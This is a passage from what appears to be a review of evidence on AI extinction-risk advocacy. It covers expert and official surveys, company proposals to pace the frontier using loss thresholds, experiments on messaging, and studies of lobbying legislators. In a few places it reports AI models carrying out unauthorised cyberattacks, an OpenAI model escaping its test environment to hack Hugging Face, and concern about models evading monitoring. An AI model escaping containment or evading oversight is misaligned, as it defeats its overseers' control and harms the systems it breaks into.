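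Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers and learn the vocabulary, so the causation could easily run the other way. The sample is also a problem, because Field recruited most of its AI safety researchers through a fellowship programme in the subject. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, these researchers averaged 1.6, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. They were only 9 percent of respondents, but even ten people who know all the terms and are very worried could account for much of a correlation this weak.

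The survey also included a small experiment, which is better suited to separating cause from effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their views before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a subject. Still, the result gives little support to the belief that sceptical researchers only need to hear the arguments.

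### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of officials are rarer. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 about a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The gap between the parties therefore halved, from 32 points to 16. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect through 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

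Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement at about the time of the second survey. Hatz and colleagues can't separate these influences, though ChatGPT reached far more people than either text. The officials also worried mostly about things other than extinction. 83 percent expected more surveillance and 69 percent more misinformation. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs, which suggests that many officials supported regulation before they had a clear idea of what it should contain.

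These officials don't write national law, although local rules sometimes influence state law, as Seattle's AI guidelines did in Washington State. The survey is also three years old, and Republicans may have changed their minds since. President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and officials often follow their party's leader.

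### The dissenters

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. He has long argued that language models learn from text without understanding the physical world and cannot plan properly, so making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

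His prediction about language models now looks wrong. AP describes frontier models in December 2026 that solve complex, multi-step problems on their own and write their own internal code. His argument about engineering is harder to judge. Engineers made jet engines safe partly by studying failures. That method would work for AI only if no early failure were catastrophic.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed sceptical case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They accept that AI may transform society as electricity did, but expect this to take decades, because companies have to reorganise their work to benefit much from a new technology. Industries where mistakes can kill people adopt new tools even more slowly. They conclude that societies would have time to adjust. They would put many safeguards outside the model. For example,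 a model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, since this would concentrate power and leave society with fewer defences if the restrictions failed.

Slow adoption offers less protection against harm that occurs before anybody adopts a system. AP reports that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which require a network connection but no customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better computer security would solve this, and for today's attacks they may well be right. The main disagreement is over whether ordinary defences would still hold against systems far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such systems will arrive in the form others fear.

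People who doubt that AI threatens extinction don't necessarily oppose rules. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and more transparency, partly because these would show whether they are wrong. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues for intervention because he thinks the people running the leading AI companies are too strange to behave reasonably. A coalition for testing and reporting could include all three, but one for banning superintelligence probably could not.

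### What company leaders proposed in late 2026

Some company leaders talk about the danger as bluntly as campaigners do. AP reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority that could inspect developers and restrict what they release. They also raised the idea of capping how much AI capabilities may grow each year.

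In September 2026 company leaders became more specific about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman replied that he agreed, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and both signed a voluntary accord with Trump that month, along with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

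On November 30 Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals within hours of each other. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Evaluators would work inside companies with roughly an employee's access. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. But he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", which is why Casar and others who want a ban find the plan too weak.

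Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that they also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The language is stronger than OpenAI's in 2023, but the proposal is weaker on enforcement. It gives no figure for the first limit and names nobody to enforce it, whereas in 2023 the company wanted an authority with powers of inspection.

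OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model reads text it was not trained on and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent (e^−0.99). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50 percent.

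Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the companies' loss scores are not comparable. Anthropic's systems split text into more tokens per word, and smaller pieces are easier to predict, so its models would appear closer to any limit than they are. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would solve most of this problem, but the companies would have to agree on the texts.

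*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's answer on December 4. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well and can make it far more capable without changing its loss. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index Anthropic uses internally.

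| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also warned that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A cap on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models bad behaviour. He would track loss along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

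This dispute is narrower than the one over the 2023 pause letter. Two leading competitors now accept that developers should stop at agreed points until they can show adequate safeguards, but they disagree about how to measure those points and have not agreed on a limit. Amodei wants Congress to write the rules, while OpenAI proposes standards that developers share among themselves.

### Are the warnings hype or self-interest?

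Critics have questioned company leaders' motives at least since the 2023 statement. Some regard the warnings as advertising, since a product that might end civilisation must be powerful and therefore worth investing in. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, for example through requirements that only large firms can afford. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, has objected to warnings about AI acting on its own from people who have invested billions in building it, and wants more attention to the harm AI already does.

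The charge became more pointed after Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, having raised $81.3 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for pretraining to resume. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the news, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. However, Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk, so even this critic believes the company postponed something.

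Commercial motives can't explain all the warnings. Hawking and others signed the 2015 letter before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and many of today's most worried experts have no AI company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was like Russian roulette. OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "real competitive cost", though outsiders can't easily check how much the pause hurt it.

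The argument that AI companies support regulation to hold back smaller competitors is more convincing for some rules than for others. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to exempt smaller projects from licences and audits, which doesn't look like an attempt to drive them out. Compulsory audits for everyone would be more suspicious. A shared limit on capabilities would help slower rivals catch up, although it would also spare the leading companies the enormous cost of racing each other.

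Self-interest could also lead companies to understate the danger. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risk very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier. A company that thought the danger unmanageable would have to close. Company leaders' public statements are therefore weak evidence that the risk is either large or small, and lawmakers have better reason to listen to experts who don't work for them. Lawmakers can still hold the leaders to what they have said. Amodei, for example, has asked for a regulator that can block his own company's models, so he can't easily oppose a bill that would create one.

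## Which messages change what people think about AI risk?

Warnings about extinction make people rate that danger as more serious, but when researchers compare messages about AI, extinction tends to come last, behind jobs, children or the environment. Campaigners draw opposite conclusions from this evidence, partly because some tests measure whether a message changes a belief, while others measure which message people find most compelling or say would move them to act.

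Campaigners disagree about framing, or which aspect of an issue a message should put first. Some open with extinction because they fear it most. Others open with harms people already know, such as lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children or data centres that use up local water, and bring in the larger dangers afterwards.

### The case for each opening

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the most detailed case for messages about familiar harms. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. They argue that people avoid reminders of death and cling to their existing beliefs when reminded of it. People also underestimate exponential growth, so stories about AI rapidly improving itself seem unrealistic. They engage more with information they can connect to their own lives. A parent can much more easily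 imagine losing a child after disturbing conversations with a chatbot than an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues add that scientists and company heads had been prominently warning of extinction for more than two years, yet Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data are volatile, as they admit, but attendance at protests gives a similar picture. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By contrast, Seattle residents sent their city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres, according to Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. The comparison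 is a little unfair, since an email takes less effort than a march and a city council can actually grant what the residents want.

This strategy works only if anger about familiar harms leads to rules that also cover catastrophic ones. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over chatbots' effects on children will produce compulsory testing, independent audits and liability rules, which governments could later extend. They compare this to environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda. But they concede that the outrage might produce only age limits and parental controls. The British research group Social Change Lab observed in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests over specific AI harms had stayed local and not joined into a wider movement.

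There is good reason to talk about extinction from the start, because a company can move a data centre or keep minors off its chatbot and still carry on building superintelligence. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published in November 2026 by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, urges people to tell friends and colleagues candidly that they fear a catastrophe. It argues that people decide which views are sensible by listening to those they trust. If so, someone who privately fears extinction but talks only about jobs helps make the fear look eccentric.

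The article also argues that the American government could stop a race to superintelligence, but only if the issue were among the country's top two or three priorities. Complaints about electricity bills seem unlikely to lead a president to negotiate a treaty with China. However, Ipsos found about the same level of fear of losing control of AI in October 2026 as in May 2023, so the article's claim that public opinion is already shifting rapidly is doubtful for that fear.

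### Ranking messages with MaxDiff

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages about AI risk and tested them on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 screens, each with four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling message on every screen. This method is called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) or best-worst scaling.

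Each person saw 15 screens of four messages, which makes 60 showings, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person (60 ÷ 18). The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. A score of 1 means that people always chose it as best, and −1 means that they always chose it as worst. The table shows example scores for four messages and one invented respondent.

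| Message | Times shown | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Chatbots can harm children | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| AI could help build weapons | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI could end humanity | 3 | 0 | 2 | −0.67 |

In the real survey, messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

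Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This suggests that people will respond to a catastrophe they can picture. Trippenbach and colleagues make a related point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. Its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has comparable memories of an AI takeover.

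Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could distort its result. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did so poorly that it pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. Without it, the average was zero, meaning respondents chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Clumsy wording could have hurt the extinction theme too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

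A bigger limitation is that MaxDiff cannot show whether any message changes people's minds. Each of the 1,063 respondents had to name one best and one worst message on each of 15 screens, so the scores average out to about zero whatever people think of the messages. The ranking could look the same whether all 18 messages greatly increased people's concern about AI or none had any effect. To measure persuasion, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that saw no messages, or answers from the same people before and after reading. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk messaging "ineffective", but their data show only that people found it less compelling than the alternatives.

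The ranking is also poor evidence of whether a message will lead people to act, because respondents only judged what they read. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore rank first in a MaxDiff test and still produce few letters to Congress.

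### Which harms people say they would act on

In March 2026, Social Change Lab looked at action more directly in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. It tested 11 arguments about AI, from algorithmic bias and surveillance to extinction, and measured people's willingness to act. Because participants were randomly assigned to arguments, a difference between the groups is evidence that the arguments had different effects.

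The lab reports in Truthout that environmental harm scored highest on its index, at 100, and extinction lowest, at 14. Job losses scored 58 and harm to relationships 38. The index shows how the arguments compare, but not how many people would act. The lab also found that anger was more strongly associated with willingness to act than fear or anxiety. Anger may move people to act, or people who are inclined to protest may also get angry more easily.

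The low score for jobs seems to contradict the Seismic Foundation's result. This might be because the foundation tested its messages on Americans, who were worried about the cost of living at the time. The question might also matter, because a topic can hold people's attention without giving them anything to do. People who live near a planned data centre can oppose the planning application and write to a councillor. The foundation did not test an environmental theme, so its survey could not show whether Americans would put the environment above jobs. Extinction came last in both countries and by both methods, which makes that result fairly credible, at least for messages read briefly in a survey.

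By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is a high share, but signing takes a few seconds when a researcher has just put the petition on the screen. The overall share also doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than people who read about water use, a comparison campaigners need more than the index.

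Other researchers should repeat the trial because the winning argument happens to suit some of the lab's supporters, though nothing suggests that the lab biased its results. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, which contains the lab's request for funding, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors, and the Truthout article urges climate organisers to take up data centres.

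### Extinction messages can still change beliefs

Extinction messages do have an effect, even though they came last in a comparison. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read no article. The other three each read a different version of an article saying that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version was frightening, one was hopeful and one mixed the two. The hopeful version emphasised promising work on reducing the risk.

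The frightening article raised people's assessment of the danger most. Among its readers, 9 percent rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the group that read nothing. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The share who called the risk "extremely low" was a third as large among the article's readers as in the group that read nothing. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

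All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. This suggests that campaigners should explain how a rule would reduce the danger, even if they also want to frighten people.

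Johanna warns readers to be cautious because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the text could have made the difference. Still, the results count against the theory that people simply shut out messages about human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed this theory from other topics and had no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

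Longer exposure also seems to work, at least on a willing audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk on March 11, 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

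About 180 people attended, and 89 completed identical surveys before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies were left largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts respond differently, but a difference would make sense, since experts had probably heard the arguments before.

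The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they already thought extinction was about as likely as not. No comparison group attended a different talk, and some people may have given a higher number to be polite. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the average shift would be too high. The result is encouraging for book tours, but it is little evidence of how the same talk would affect people who had not chosen to hear it.

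Messages about ordinary harms can change opinions too. In a national survey of 3,165 Americans in May 2024, researchers gave some people a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI in everyday areas such as jobs, health care and education. The articles affected what people expected from AI and how much they supported its further development. A single sentence probably isn't enough to change people's minds. In an earlier experiment that used one, sometimes with a picture, support for developing AI was 58 percent among people who got no message, 59 percent after a positive sentence and 55 percent after a warning that AI could end humanity.

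### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that extinction warnings attract so much attention that they distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public debate about risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and said the discussion should focus on actual risks.

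*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this worry in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British, between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a comparison group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

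The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, which is modest but reasonable for a few headlines. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly on one measure.

One result did hint at distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was well within chance. The earlier drop was most likely a fluke.

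*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the study, concludes that the claim about distraction is simply false. That is right about individuals, who can easily worry about two dangers at once. But it goes too far as an answer to the critics, because newspapers have limited front-page space, parliamentary committees hold a limited number of hearings, and an online survey cannot measure how editors, funders and politicians divide their time. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi himself concluded that public debate should not be "either-or".

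Judging by the experiments, mentioning extinction is unlikely to make an audience care less about deepfakes or jobs, so that is not a reason for campaigners to avoid the subject. The experiments also give campaigners a reason to start with immediate harms, since even people who had just read about existential risk thought AI was more likely to cause those.

### Using a real incident

The American research firm Engagious tried to combine the two approaches in focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a four-step message that starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers a recent incident, catastrophic risks and, finally,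 specific rules.

The first-round script cited warnings from company leaders Musk, Altman and Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed real, including to conservatives.

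This suggests that campaigners have relied too heavily on famous signatories, at least when speaking to conservatives. It also fits the argument that people respond to dangers they can picture. But Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which participants liked much better. The firm gives no sample sizes or scores, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident.

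The order of the steps is also untested. Campaigners disagree about whether to start with familiar harms or with catastrophe. Engagious expected from the start that it would have to begin with current problems, and it does not describe a version that began with extinction. Its results show that one sequence that moves from familiar harms to catastrophic ones can work in a focus group, but not that it works better than starting with catastrophe.

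In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script, including government testing, incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Campaigners who want only those rules may not need to convince anyone that AI could kill everybody. Those who want to ban superintelligence probably do, because a ban makes little sense to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

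How a message describes the rules also matters. Conservatives in the groups were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Stone's *UK AI Compass Report* describes a British dial test of five messages on AI policy. The most successful ones named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages that held nobody accountable lost their appeal once people thought about them.

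### Time, opposition and behaviour

Johanna, Hoes and Gilardi, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions shortly after people read or heard the message, so these tests don't measure how long an effect lasts. A new law usually takes months or years to pass, so a change of opinion that fades within a week is of little use to campaigners. They would need to know whether the change lasts a month, and how often people would have to hear the message again.

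Most participants also heard only one side. At Harvard, Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, but Soares could answer them immediately. Engagious tested an optimistic script opposing regulation, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy, but Engagious describes the script's arguments as weak. An industry campaign could afford better writers and could focus on the argument that American rules would not bind China, which already troubled some conservative men in the groups. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so campaigners may have an answer, but nobody has tested it against a professional opponent.

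The most serious gap is the shortage of evidence on behaviour. Johanna asked people whether they intended to read more about AI risk or talk about it, and found small increases after the frightening and hopeful articles. But people may not act on their intentions, or even on a real change of opinion. In two large experiments with 14,779 people, researchers used conversational AI to persuade participants on various issues and to get them to sign real petitions or give money to charity. It raised petition signing by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. If the same is true of campaign messages about AI, the message that changes the most minds could be a poor choice for getting people to write to politicians.

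Climate campaigners have tested messages outside surveys. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which researchers and Extinction Rebellion ran Facebook advertisements that reached more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. They varied the pictures and whether the text urged or politely invited people to come to a local event, to see which version drew more engagement. An AI safety group could randomly assign people to see advertisements about extinction, jobs or data centres, and count how many in each group wrote to their representative.

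## What moves lawmakers on AI risk?

Lawmakers will often listen to arguments about AI risk, and some will sign a statement afterwards. But the best experiments give little reason to expect an outside advocate to change many lawmakers' positions on a particular bill. Information has worked better when it came from a legislature's own staff and, in one experiment, when it described the views of legislators' own voters. Most of these experiments took place in American state legislatures, and only one concerned AI policy.

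### Getting an office's attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested how to interest legislators in AI. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed webinar invitations to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned which message each office got. Some got a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only a description of the think tank and a link to its website.

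Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control group and expert information raised it by 28 percent, a difference too small to show that either works better. Messages about the economy and international competition did no better than messages about ethics. In a later summary, Schiff and Schiff add that this was true in both parties. Advocates therefore don't have to present AI as a race with China to engage lawmakers.

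"Engagement" here meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending the webinar, and few legislators respond to unsolicited emails. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* describes a similar 2021 trial on behavioural health, in which 18.7 percent of 6,509 state legislators viewed the first email, 3.2 percent clicked a link and 0.3 percent asked for a consultation. If about 3 percent of the control group in the AI experiment engaged, a 34 percent increase would mean about one more office engaging in every hundred. In the health trial, the email legislators opened most often got no more clicks than the others, so open rates can be a misleading sign of interest.

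Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with the AI emails, presumably because legislators and their staff had more time to read them. States with less experience of AI policy also engaged more. However, Schiff and Schiff ran the experiment a year before ChatGPT, when emails about AI were still a novelty to legislators.

Legislators who click on a story don't necessarily agree with it, either. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) reports that stories in favour of public investment in childcare could reduce state legislators' support for it. Nobody knows whether stories about AI have the same effect, because Schiff and Schiff did not measure legislators' views on any policy.

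### Changing a position on a bill

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, came closer to measuring the outcome advocates want. Between 2016 and 2018, they ran four experiments with three lobbyists promoting real legislation in two states. In each, the lobbyist gave policy information to randomly chosen legislators. None produced a significant increase in legislators' public support for the legislation.

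The first experiment most resembles an AI risk briefing. A disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and still had strong relationships there briefed members in person about bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and explained four of 16 bills to each. They were no more likely to cosponsor those bills than legislators who got no briefing.

When a member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information, their support rose by more than 10 percentage points. But the staffer's briefings had, by chance, covered two popular bills too often. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues put the increase at about 4 points. They suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates, even well-connected ones.

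This comparison involves only one advocate and one staffer, so their personal manner could explain some of the difference. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer says he gave such briefings himself, to about 75 legislators, on behalf of a caucus. So the evidence that briefings work may depend on very few people.

In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information and asked for a supportive tweet, but hardly anyone tweeted. Over two years, legislators who never received the lobbyist's research endorsed his programmes 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for those who received it in both years. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted. With so few tweets, the experiments could detect a large effect but not a small one, so their results are weaker evidence than those from the face-to-face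 briefings.

AI safety advocates might do better than Camp and colleagues' lobbyists for two reasons. Most legislators have less firm views on frontier AI than on veterans and colleges. The lobbyists also approached legislators after the bills were largely final, whereas AI safety briefings usually come earlier, when an advocate may have more influence over which problems a legislature takes up and what goes into the first draft.

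*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), a dissertation based on the same kind of experiment, suggests why briefings sometimes work. Information reduced legislators' uncertainty and helped most with bills they were already inclined to support. Zelizer also found that cues from close colleagues determined far more positions than earlier research had suggested. Persuading one respected member could therefore have as much effect as persuading several members with little influence on their colleagues.

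State legislators working on AI rely on each other. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private Signal group called "Frontier AI Legislators", where Democrats from across the country share bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying. An advocate who helps one member write a good bill may reach the rest through the chat. But because the group includes only Democrats, it could also help turn AI safety into one party's cause.

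### Telling lawmakers what voters think

In the summer of 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about spending proposals that the governor had put to a special session of the legislature. They gave half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions. This is stronger evidence than clicks or tweets because it concerns votes.

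A later re-analysis suggested that the information had also spread between like-minded legislators, which would have made the total effect nearly twice as large. Coppock (2016) withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* after finding a coding error. Advocates shouldn't assume that a legislator who receives a poll will pass it on.

Legislators may not look at data on their constituents' opinions, either. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 legislators to view such data. Only 11 percent did, and they became no better at judging what their constituents thought. The New Mexico survey probably worked better because it covered a few proposals that were about to come to a vote. National polls on AI, by contrast, reveal little about opinion in any one district and usually cover rules that no legislature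 is about to consider.

Some campaigners now use local polls to put pressure on lawmakers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, a critical account, the advocacy group Encode AI commissioned a poll in Utah that found broad support for an AI safety bill, then cited the result in mass text messages urging voters to press their representatives. Encode AI could test fairly cheaply whether the texts influence representatives by texting voters in randomly chosen districts first and comparing how representatives act there and in the other districts.

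PauseAI claims that lawmakers need to hear from voters. The nearest thing to a test of this claim is an experiment by Yan, which Camp and colleagues describe. A phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's legislation, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. This fits PauseAI's claim, but limited evidence from one experiment on another subject is a weak basis for a movement.

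Email is a weaker signal than a phone call, and AI may weaken it further. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 32,000 constituent messages to about 7,000 state legislators. The legislators answered 17.3 percent of the messages written by people and 15.4 percent of those written by GPT-3, now a very old model. If offices can't tell whether a real voter wrote a message, they have good reason to give mass emails less weight.

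A study of state legislatures described in CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) found that lawmakers follow both constituents and national politicians when choosing issues, and that politically engaged partisans in their states influence them more than other voters do. This is a disadvantage for AI safety, which has broad support but so far few partisans who treat it as their main cause.

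Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared public discussion of AI with what members of Congress said about it. Public attention tended to come before politicians' attention only when the public was discussing AI's economic side, not ethical concerns. The data come from before ChatGPT, and one group's attention can precede another's without causing it. Still, the result gives campaigners who want to reach Congress some reason to mention jobs.

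### How ControlAI briefs British politicians

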